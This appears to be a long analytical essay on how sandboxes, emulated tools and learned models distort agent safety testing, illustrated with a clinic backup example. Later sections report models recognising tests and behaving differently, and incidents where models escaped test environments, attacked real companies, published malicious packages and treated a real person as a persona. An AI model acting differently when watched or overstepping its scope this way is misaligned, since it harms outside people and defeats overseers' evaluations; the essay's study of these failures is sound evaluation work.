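*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) is a collection of 356 safety tests in which agents use real tools inside a Docker container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. If an agent deletes a file, the file is actually removed from the container.

A container can't run a real bank or social network, so test builders write stand-ins for such services. *LPS-Bench* (2026) uses mock file systems and web browsers so that no action reaches a live system. Some stand-ins keep their own database, so a meeting the agent adds to a calendar is still there later, while others only return "OK".

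Having a language model write the replies takes less work. *PhGPO* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model receives the tool's name and description, the agent's request and the recent history, and imitates the tool's output without running the tool. *ParaAgent* (2026) combines fixed rules that reject malformed requests, a model trained on 241,949 recorded exchanges with real tools that answers the valid ones, and a store of earlier replies that avoids repeated work.

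Models of the screen learn from recordings of real programs in use. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents one for office software. The model first describes in text what an action would change, then generates the next screenshot.

| Copy | What produces the consequences | Arrows to trust most | Arrows likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated real software | The programs themselves | Those inside the container, such as log detail → log size | Those through networks, shared hardware and other people |
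| Real software with stand-ins | The programs, plus whatever the stand-in's author wrote | Those between the real programs | Side effects inside the replaced services |
| Tools with invented replies | A language model's idea of a plausible reply | Common, direct effects, after checking | Side effects, and anything peculiar to the real system |
| Learned model of the next screen | Patterns in recordings | Visible effects that were frequent in the recordings | Those through files, running programs and other hidden state |

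A copy can look realistic and still lack these causal links. *WebForge* (2026) fills its generated websites with text and pictures from live ones, and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. These features make the tests realistically harder but only affect what the agent sees. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) warns that a learned copy only approximates things like payment processing, so an agent may do badly on a live system that looks identical.

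### What isolation cuts

In the clinic's sandbox, two weeks of detailed logging at 30 gigabytes a night would leave 420 gigabytes of logs on one disk and 14 good backups on the other. Every program would have behaved as its real counterpart does. Using separate disks helps limit the damage from mistakes in the sandbox, but it also removes the causal path from the logs to the backups, because the logs can't use up the backups' disk space.

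Isolation also removes other ways the agent's actions can affect the backup. On the real network, the agent could delete a cloud volume, as happened at PocketOS, but in a container without network access the same request only produces an error message. If the agent rents extra computing power and the clinic reaches its spending limit, the provider may suspend the account that stores the off-site backups. The sandbox doesn't reproduce this because nothing there is billed. It also has no nurse entering notes, whereas if the agent restarts the real database while a nurse is typing, the backup may complete without those notes.

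In the classification of simulator errors, these are omitted variables and arrows. The difference is that somebody omitted most of them on purpose and can list them. The list won't include a shared disk that the builders never knew about. (Isolation can also be less complete than its builders believe, as several incidents in 2026 showed.)

A stand-in can remove every arrow into the protected quantity. If a substitute backup service answers "backup complete" to every request, the backup cannot fail in the copy, so no action will seem to affect it. The owners should first break the backup on purpose, for example by filling its disk, and check that the copy reports a failure. Passing this check doesn't prove much, because the clinic's two-disk sandbox would also pass. A full backup disk stops the backup there, but the path from the logs is still missing.

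### Recording what the agent tried to do

A sandbox can block an action's effect and still record the attempt. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) places observers inside each container to log tool calls and the state of the environment. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, separately score whether an agent goes along with an attacker's request, whether the audit records contain evidence of harm, and whether the sandbox's tools or data were harmed. For a protected quantity, a recorded request to delete a volume should count against the action even if the sandbox had no volume to delete, though someone still has to know what the real volume holds.

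Recording outward calls would not have revealed the clinic's shared disk, because writing to a log file isn't an outward call. The owners would also need to record how much disk space, memory and processor time each action uses. They could then replace "detailed logging has no effect on the backup" with "detailed logging uses 30 gigabytes a night", which is true in both the sandbox and the clinic. Anyone who knows that the real disk has 400 gigabytes free can work out how the logging will affect the backup.

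Blocking a call also changes what happens next, because an agent that gets an error may try something else. A stand-in that reports success avoids this, but later steps can fail if the change it reports never happened. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* illustrates this with two functions in a payroll program. One looks up the average salary, and a tester can safely make it return 50, a value from a successful run, because the lookup changes nothing. The other updates a salary. If the tester makes it return "OK" without updating anything, later parts of the program will go wrong for reasons unrelated to the bug. The method therefore fakes replies only for functions that developers have marked as changing nothing. By the same reasoning, a stand-in for a service that changes things should make the change in its own database and log it.

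The owners could find the shared disk without an experiment by comparing the two systems' configurations. A list of which folders are on which disk would show that logs and backups share a disk at the clinic but not in the sandbox. Each such difference is a candidate for a selection node, which marks a mechanism that may differ between the sandbox and the real system.

Larger systems are harder to compare. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) notes that the dependencies between microservices change while they run and often don't appear in any fixed configuration. In *CausIL*, Chakraborty, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe a small service at Adobe that went through 1,117 instances in three months, with a median life of 350 minutes, so a comparison could be out of date within hours. Configurations also omit how a provider's service behaves. Railway, for example, has different rules for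 deletions made from the dashboard and deletions made by a program.

### ToolEmu

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) was an early system for testing agents without running any tools; GPT-4 emulated them. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 36 toolkits, with 144 test cases in nine risk categories. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox.

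*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses ToolEmu for its experiments, explains that the users in these tests mean no harm but leave out important information, so an agent can do damage by making an unjustified assumption. The toolkits include banking, medical records, door locks and traffic control. ToolEmu also has an adversarial version of the emulator that sets up situations in which the agent is likely to fail.

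Human reviewers accepted 68.8 per cent of the emulated failures as real risks and rejected the other 31.2 per cent. The 2026 survey calls the second figure a false positive rate, but that term means the share of safe runs wrongly reported as failures. Neither figure covers harmful actions that looked harmless in the emulator, and those matter most for a protected quantity.

An emulator of this kind may still be useful alongside a sandbox. Language models are trained on a lot of text about servers, including how logs fill disks. An adversarial emulator might well simulate a full disk shared by logs and backups, which the clinic's sandbox could never produce. The scenario would be based on servers in general, but the owners could check in a minute whether it applies to theirs, so such warnings are worth reading if two out of three are realistic.

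### How accurate are emulated tools?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as emulators on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the complete stored data and the tool's source code, which is more than many emulators get. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the data. The researchers compared its answers with the results of running the code.

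| Changes the tool really made | Predictions with all data correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive changes, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable. Across all calls that changed something, the models were right 10 to 23 per cent of the time. Letting the models reason first helped little, with five of them scoring between 19 and 25 per cent. Newer models may do better.

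An emulator that always answered "nothing changed" would score 100 per cent in the first row, so the near-perfect scores there don't show that the models can detect changes. When a tool made five or more changes, many of the models listed none. An emulator's report of no effect is therefore weak evidence that the code it imitates would have no effect, and even weaker evidence about the real environment.

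The models were especially bad at predicting side effects. One tool, which records the return of equipment, changes four fields and adds an entry to a log, and no model predicted all of this correctly. When a prediction involving three or more changes was wrong and the tool had created new records, the models left out new records in 68 to 79 per cent of cases. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong predictions came with a fully correct reply, so an agent would have had no sign of the error. Four models also rejected a valid request to store wildlife sightings by inventing rules, and three of those claimed that a latitude of 38.75 was invalid.

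The scoring was strict, and around a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value that nobody could predict from the code, such as the exact time of the call. A wrong timestamp rarely affects a protected quantity, but a missing record might.

Emulators are much more accurate when their builders have recorded how the real tools behave. For *MCP-Persona* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues sent valid and deliberately invalid requests to real services through test accounts, and had a language model write stand-in programs from the results. They tested the stand-ins for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service, against 50 recorded calls to the real service. The stand-ins succeeded or failed as Lark had in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for emulated tools based only on the documentation. The documentation-only version rejected 13 of the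 25 requests that Lark had accepted and accepted 8 of the 25 that Lark had rejected.

This result depended on experiments with the real service, which were acceptable because the test accounts held nothing valuable. The researchers also gave each stand-in exactly the data that Lark held at the time of the call. So the 94 per cent shows that the stand-ins handled requests correctly, but not that an agent's actions would have the same effects across a whole company's accounts.

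### The same screen with a different future

A model that predicts the next screen is also limited because a screen shows only part of a computer's state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists the clipboard, unsaved changes, stored files and running programs among the things a screen can hide.

In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether three learned models could predict outcomes that depend on earlier events. They built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. Both situations in a pair had the same screen and the same next action, but an earlier difference, such as whether the user had moved a file, led to different outcomes. They counted a pair as correct only if the model predicted both outcomes.

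| Information given to the model | Pairs correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% |
| Full record of earlier steps as well | 5–16% |
| Earlier steps organised by the best existing memory method | 31–37% |
| Hidden state, as estimated by a specially trained model | 60–77% |
| True hidden state | 70–89% |

The zero in the first row is unavoidable. A model that gives the same answer to identical inputs can't be right both times when the outcomes differ, however much data it trained on. If the two histories are equally common, its best prediction is a probability of one half for each outcome. The clinic's settings page likewise looks the same whether 400 gigabytes are free or four, so a model given only that page can't predict which backup will fail.

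Giving the model the history helped much less than giving it the hidden state. The researchers found that a model could still mix up two files even when it had a record of which file the user had moved and which move the user had cancelled. The clinic's owners would therefore do better to give a learned model the current free space than two weeks of logs to work it out from.

### Plans that work only in the copy

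Another way to judge a learned copy is to let an agent complete a task in it and then repeat the same actions in the original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this with text-based environments. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the success rate of agents that worked directly in the original. The ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, but only 0.67 for an online shop, where search results vary widely. The originals were themselves simulators, so these ratios measure how well one simulator imitates another.

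*AdvSim2Real* (2026) had agents attempt 150 web tasks three times each, both in a learned model and in a real browser. Depending on the version of the agent, between 35.6 and 51.8 per cent of the paired attempts succeeded only in the learned model, while 0.9 to 2.4 per cent succeeded only in the browser. Some of the gap may exist because the browser test rejected any action in the wrong format. But success only in the learned model was so much more common that an owner should expect such a model to make plans look better than they are.

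These studies count completed tasks, but an agent can complete its task while damaging something else. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a copy by whether the agent makes the same decisions in it as in the real environment, since predicted text can look right and still lead to plans that fail. That is a better test of usefulness, but it isn't enough for the clinic. With a copy that never shows a full disk, the agent might leave detailed logging on, just as it would on the real server, and the copy's flaw would go unnoticed until the real disk filled and the backup failed.

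*Gecko* (2026) lets an agent rehearse its tool calls in a simulator and then hands the successful plan to an agent with real tools. Rehearsal can catch a wrong command before it does harm. But if the simulator omits a side effect, a harmful plan will count as successful.

A copy can also change what the agent tends to do. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), agents trained on live web search went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 1.5. Agents trained on simulated search went up to 4.0, because the simulated results were designed to omit details. The owners' record of an agent's actions in a copy may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do at the clinic.

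### Injected faults and generated data

Most interventions in adaptive debugging change only a program's timing, for instance by delaying one part or making two parts take turns. In Npgsql, a program that connects applications to a database, 14 unusual behaviours accompanied an occasional crash, but only three were causally related to it. Interventions can separate these three from the rest.

Faults are also useful for testing whether a method can find causes. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested 21 methods for finding the source of a failure. They used artificial data and three running demonstration systems: two online shops and Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services. Programs imitated 100 to 200 simultaneous users while the researchers overloaded processors, leaked memory, strained disks, and delayed or dropped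 network messages.

Each method ranked the possible sources of the failure. The score averages how often the true source was in the top one, two, three, four and five, so a perfect method scores 1. The table gives results for two artificial datasets with 50 variables and, for two of the running systems, averages over the five kinds of fault. The four methods other than CausalRCA need to know when the failure began, and here they had the correct time.

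| Method | Artificial data, RCD generator | Artificial data, CIRCA generator | Online Boutique (12 services) | Train Ticket (64 services) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| RCD | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| CIRCA | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CausalRCA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| NSigma | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BARO | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

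Performance on artificial data did not reliably predict performance on running systems. Someone who relied on the RCD generator would have chosen RCD, which did little better than guessing on Train Ticket. Someone who relied on the CIRCA generator would have chosen BARO, the best choice, but would also have rejected CausalRCA and the CIRCA method, which both did well on Online Boutique. Pham and colleagues suggest that the generators create the wrong kind of fault. The RCD generator changes the probabilities that govern a variable, while real faults often show up as a surge in processor use or a drop in workload.

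NSigma and BARO, the two best methods on the running systems, look for the measurements that changed most after the failure and don't build a causal graph. This works well for finding a fault that has already happened, but it doesn't tell an owner which actions could cause the next one. The methods that do learn graphs had trouble on artificial data. Their best scores were 0.54 with 10 variables and 0.38 with 50, on a measure that penalises both missing and false arrows and equals 1 for a perfect graph.

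Engineers can improve such graphs by ruling out arrows in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving their algorithm a list of impossible arrows improved its accuracy by a factor of 3.5. But they assumed that instances of the same service don't interfere with each other through shared hardware, because containers isolate them. A similar assumption about the clinic's programs would have ruled out the shared disk from the start.

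*Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) proposes that engineers treat every software change as an intervention and log it with whatever else changed at the time. It lists methods for carrying causal findings from one version of a system to the next among the research priorities for the next three to five years. Until such methods exist, companies can use a canary release, which gives a change to a small share of users, perhaps a tenth, before everyone else. This is an experiment on the real system, so it poses the same risks to a protected quantity as any other such trial.

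## When the agent recognises the sandbox

In most of the clinic's experiments, the owners set the action themselves, so what the agent believes about its surroundings doesn't matter. Log files grow just as fast whether or not the agent suspects a test. The owners only have to keep the agent from reacting, because if it sees the disk filling and deletes old logs, it becomes part of the causal path from logging to the backup.

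The owners also need to know what the agent will do when it chooses for itself, such as whether it will ever stop a running backup to free memory for another program. The agent's policy, the rule that turns what it sees into commands, is then a mechanism on the path to the backup. If the agent can recognise the sandbox and acts differently there, the policy needs a selection node, which marks a difference between the copy and the real servers. The agent could recognise the sandbox from many clues, including that the patients are made up, no nurse ever types a note, and requests over links cut by the isolation return errors.

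Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning that an AI model represents or says that someone is testing it rather than using it for real.

### A harmful action in 1.45 per cent of runs

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 90 per cent of its sandbox runs. It acts harmfully in 0.5 per cent of those runs and in 10 per cent of the rest. The sandbox then shows a rate of

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

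If the real servers arouse no suspicion, the rate there is 10 per cent, about seven times as high.

If the owners add the agent's suspicion to the graph, the selection node moves from the policy to suspicion, and they can reweight as in the busier clinic calculation, with suspicion in place of load. For example, if the agent suspects a test on 30 per cent of real nights, they should expect 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.15%.

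To do this, the owners need enough runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test. A thousand sandbox runs would include about 100 of these, and 10 harmful actions among them would put the rate of harmful actions without suspicion between 5 and 18 per cent. If the agent suspected a test in 99 per cent of runs, only about 10 would remain, with a 35 per cent chance that none of them contained a harmful action. If it always suspects a test, the sandbox rate will be 0.5 per cent however many runs the owners do, and the rate without suspicion could be anything.

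Even the difference between 0.5 and 10 per cent may not be due entirely to suspicion, because suspicion was not randomly assigned. A clumsily written scenario may both make the agent suspicious and give it little reason to stop the backup. Removing the suspicion from those runs would not raise their rate to 10 per cent.

People have deliberately built products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test, from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and ran the full exhaust controls only then. Researchers who measured exhaust during road driving found that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some malicious software looks for signs of an analyst's machine, such as a mouse that never moves, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Programmers wrote those rules, but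 a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

### Asking, reading and probing

To reweight by suspicion, the owners have to measure it. As Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, asking the agent after a run what it thought the run was for doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while it was working, because the question may have given it the idea.

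Evaluators can read the reasoning that the agent writes as it works, usually by having another language model flag any remark about being in a test. The share of runs flagged is a lower limit on how often the agent recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The remaining option is to look at the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers give it pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and average the difference between the two lists:

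v = (1/n) Σ (a_real − a_test)

A linear probe then scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie in the direction v.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent. Unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of being tested.

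Probe results also differ from written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built probes for six openly available models, using 16 pairs of prompts for each probe. When given a random benchmark question and a random real conversation, each model's best probe scored the benchmark question as more test-like over 70 per cent of the time. The researchers then collected three replies to each of 1,000 test prompts and used a judge model to look for signs of awareness. For every model, the judge found none in at least 93.9 per cent of replies. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a probe pointing in a random direction did as well or better.

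Part of this may be because the judge nearly always gives a zero, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict. The probes may also have picked up something other than recognition. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in length, tone and subject, and a model's activations can encode that a prompt reads like an exam question without the model treating it as a test. Still, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the test side, the models wrote more about being in a test, so the direction has some influence on their output.

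Donnelly and colleagues wanted a case where they knew the right answer, so they trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5 per cent of replies, and in 94 per cent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently did better than chance.

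That result is discouraging for what they consider an easy case, though the sign is an imperfect label. In two sets of agent tasks, it appeared in only 0.4 and 6.3 per cent of replies, even when the instructions mentioned an evaluation.

Testers often handle awareness by removing the runs in which a judge has flagged it and checking whether the result changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) used this check when comparing hints in a user's message with hints in a tool's output. On 11 of 15 models, the judge flagged awareness in fewer than 5 per cent of runs in every condition, and removing the flagged runs never reduced the difference between the two kinds of hint by more than 0.002. This is good evidence that flagged awareness didn't cause the difference, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the models didn't express.

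At the clinic, unspoken awareness would do a lot of damage to the estimate. Suppose the agent mentions its suspicion in only half of the runs where it has one. After the owners remove the flagged runs, the rest consist of 45 silent suspecting runs for every 10 unsuspecting ones. The harmful rate among them is

(0.45 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 10%) / 0.55 = 2.2%

and the owners would take this for the unsuspecting rate, which is really 10 per cent.

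For the newest models, there may be hardly any runs left after filtering. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as people intend. That figure would include cases where the model raised the possibility and then dismissed it, so it doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being tested. But if raising the possibility is enough to make a model more careful, only four runs in 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

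### Whether awareness changes behaviour

If a model recognises a test but acts as it would have anyway, the causal diagram does not need the selection node. Researchers have looked for an effect of recognition on behaviour by editing what a model has written about being in a test and letting it continue from there, which intervenes on the model's stated awareness.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of training meant to reduce covert actions, such as withholding information that a user should have. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The training also made the remarks more common, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for one OpenAI model and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for another, so some of the improvement from the training may have come from the models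 recognising the tests.

Knecht and colleagues (2026) also inserted and removed statements of awareness in openly available reasoning models, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Donnelly and colleagues cite both studies and list further results that don't settle the matter. Models that mention tests more often also tend to behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. Pushing a model's activations towards or away from awareness has changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. Models that have learned in training how evaluations work may act more safely without mentioning one.

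The two editing studies used different models and measured different things, so both could be right. But neither changed recognition itself. If a model has recognised a test, deleting the sentence that says so leaves whatever prompted it in the model's input. Inserting such a sentence may also have little effect if the model sees no reason to agree with it. These edits could therefore show no effect even if recognition does influence behaviour, which makes a null result weaker evidence than it seems and harder to interpret than a large effect.

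Whether an effect is small also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing odds instead of percentage points, because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change than a rise from 50 to 54. If the clinic's agent stopped 1.5 per cent of backups normally but only 0.5 per cent when it suspected a sandbox, the effect would be one percentage point, and most studies would miss it. The real servers would still lose backups at three times the rate seen in the sandbox.

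Evaluators have begun to treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to withhold a verdict. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's published description of Opus 4.6, which says that the testing organisation Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in early checks, but that the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much. UK AISI found in its own tests that neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that they acted differently because they recognised the tests.

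Anthropic's investigators used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity, so they didn't rely only on counting its remarks about being tested. They judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of test transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimates whether this made the choices safer or less safe, or by how much. Without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader can't tell whether the test results overstate or understate the model's safety.

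Sandbox results could make an agent look more dangerous than it would be on real servers. A model that thinks someone is checking its behaviour has a reason to be careful, but one that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in deleting things. That belief is correct in the sandbox, but it becomes dangerous if the model holds it in a real environment.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

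In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, and a later search found a fourth. All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look.

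- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had failed to find a way to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It wrote that the company was real, but assumed that it belonged to the exercise.
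- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The repository removed the package within about an hour.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched for it, spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was genuine, decided that it was a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

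Early on, Mythos 5 had come close to recognising that it was on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable. It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models treated real systems as simulated because they believed the false information they had been given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdrew that explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

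One reason was that Mythos 5 judged the same evidence differently out of context. Anthropic showed each reply the model had received to a fresh copy of it, separately from the others, and asked whether the reply came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the reply to be real in its reasoning for 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original could ignore it and did so for 27 per cent of its actions. But for the other 72 per cent, it described the reply as part of the simulation.

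In more telling experiments, Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the network was real, and reran the model from there. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

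The clinic's reweighting relied on the assumption that suspicion determines how the agent acts. In this experiment, the model's statements about its surroundings varied a great deal but its actions did not, so sorting its runs by stated belief would have predicted very little. In the internal research model, a close relative, stated belief did change behaviour. When Anthropic began that model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time, compared with 14 per cent of the time after a neutral opening and never after a statement that the internet was simulated.

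That model's decision to stop had been the most reassuring part of the July account. But when Anthropic replayed the moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Someone who had seen only the original run would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

Instructions about scope also became less effective as the model took more steps. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to touch only the named systems was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when it had taken three steps since the reminder. The replays all started partway through a run, after the model had chosen its course, and another model supplied the replies, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

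Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts when it called its surroundings simulated. The model did so explicitly in 234 actions, and in 19 per cent of these, a tool that translates activations into sentences produced a description of something real. The company regards this as weak evidence, because the tool's output can be made up.

### A person described as a persona

UK AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in the same month. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as they usually did then, and the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and described the stranger as a "persona".

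Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much evidence it would take to stop the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to say, in up to 16 ways, that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. They either let the model continue, with simulated replies, or asked it about the attack. When asked after about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

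So a correct answer about the situation did not predict correct behaviour in it. The clinic's owners therefore can't confirm just by asking their agent that it can tell the real servers from the sandbox. The PocketOS agent gave a sensible explanation of its mistake after it had deleted the data.

Even a rare mistake can do harm. If the clinic's agent mistakes the real servers for a test on one night in 200, and tries something destructive on half of those nights, the owners can expect to lose a backup about once every 400 nights. A sandbox can't measure how often the agent makes this mistake, because an agent in a sandbox is correct when it concludes that it is being tested.

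### The same behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. In each, the tested model began with a summary of failed attempts, and a language model generated everything the tested model saw. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, the main reason it gave when it didn't, and how often it wrote that its tools' output was fabricated.

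| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Wrote that tool output was fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
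| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Several of these numbers could be misleading if read as real-world rates. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote, correctly, that its tools' output was fabricated, so 32 per cent may be too high, though the researchers point out that the attacks still broke its instructions. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because obstacles stopped it, and a different environment might not have them.

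The low attack rates of the newer Anthropic models may be underestimates. In 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 suggested in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation, and when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45 per cent. The later models did both much more often. The researchers therefore say they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

Anthropic also reproduced its own incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The two newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. UK AISI used different scenarios and a different definition of harm. Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both sets of tests, but the newer models' rates, roughly 30 per cent in Anthropic's tests and 1 per cent or less in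 UK AISI's, are too far apart to use either as an estimate of what those models would do on real systems.

### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make the sandbox harder to recognise, which has partly worked for coding agents. Four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI did little better than chance when asked to tell transcripts of the best simulated coding sessions from transcripts of real ones. The clinic's owners could start their sandbox from a recording of a real night, with the names changed, instead of inventing patients.

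A sandbox is hardest to make realistic where its builders have cut links for safety. A live connection to the off-site backups would make the sandbox more convincing but would also let the agent delete them. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, which makes them safer but may make them easier to recognise as tests.

A model that has been through many very realistic tests also has some reason to doubt a real target when it later meets one. Anthropic noted in its July account that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so realistic details alone are not clear evidence that a target is real. The more closely the sandbox imitates the clinic's servers, the less the agent can rely on appearances to tell that it has left.

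The owners could instead try to make the agent as suspicious in real use as it is in a test. They might tell it, truthfully, that any session could be a test and that it should always act as though the consequences were real. Anthropic asks much the same of its models in its published principles, according to cheema. If suspicion were equally common in both places and had the same effect, the 1.45 per cent figure would also be right for the real servers. Even then, the agent may find some sessions much more suspicious than others, and the owners would have to measure that difference with the same unreliable instruments.

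### Reducing awareness from inside

Testers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress recognition directly. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, tried this on six small models, using 200 prompts that the models had labelled as tests. They rewrote the prompts to remove exam-like wording and pushed the activations away from the direction associated with tests. Rewriting alone changed the label to "real use" 48 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent for pushing alone and 70.58 per cent for both together.

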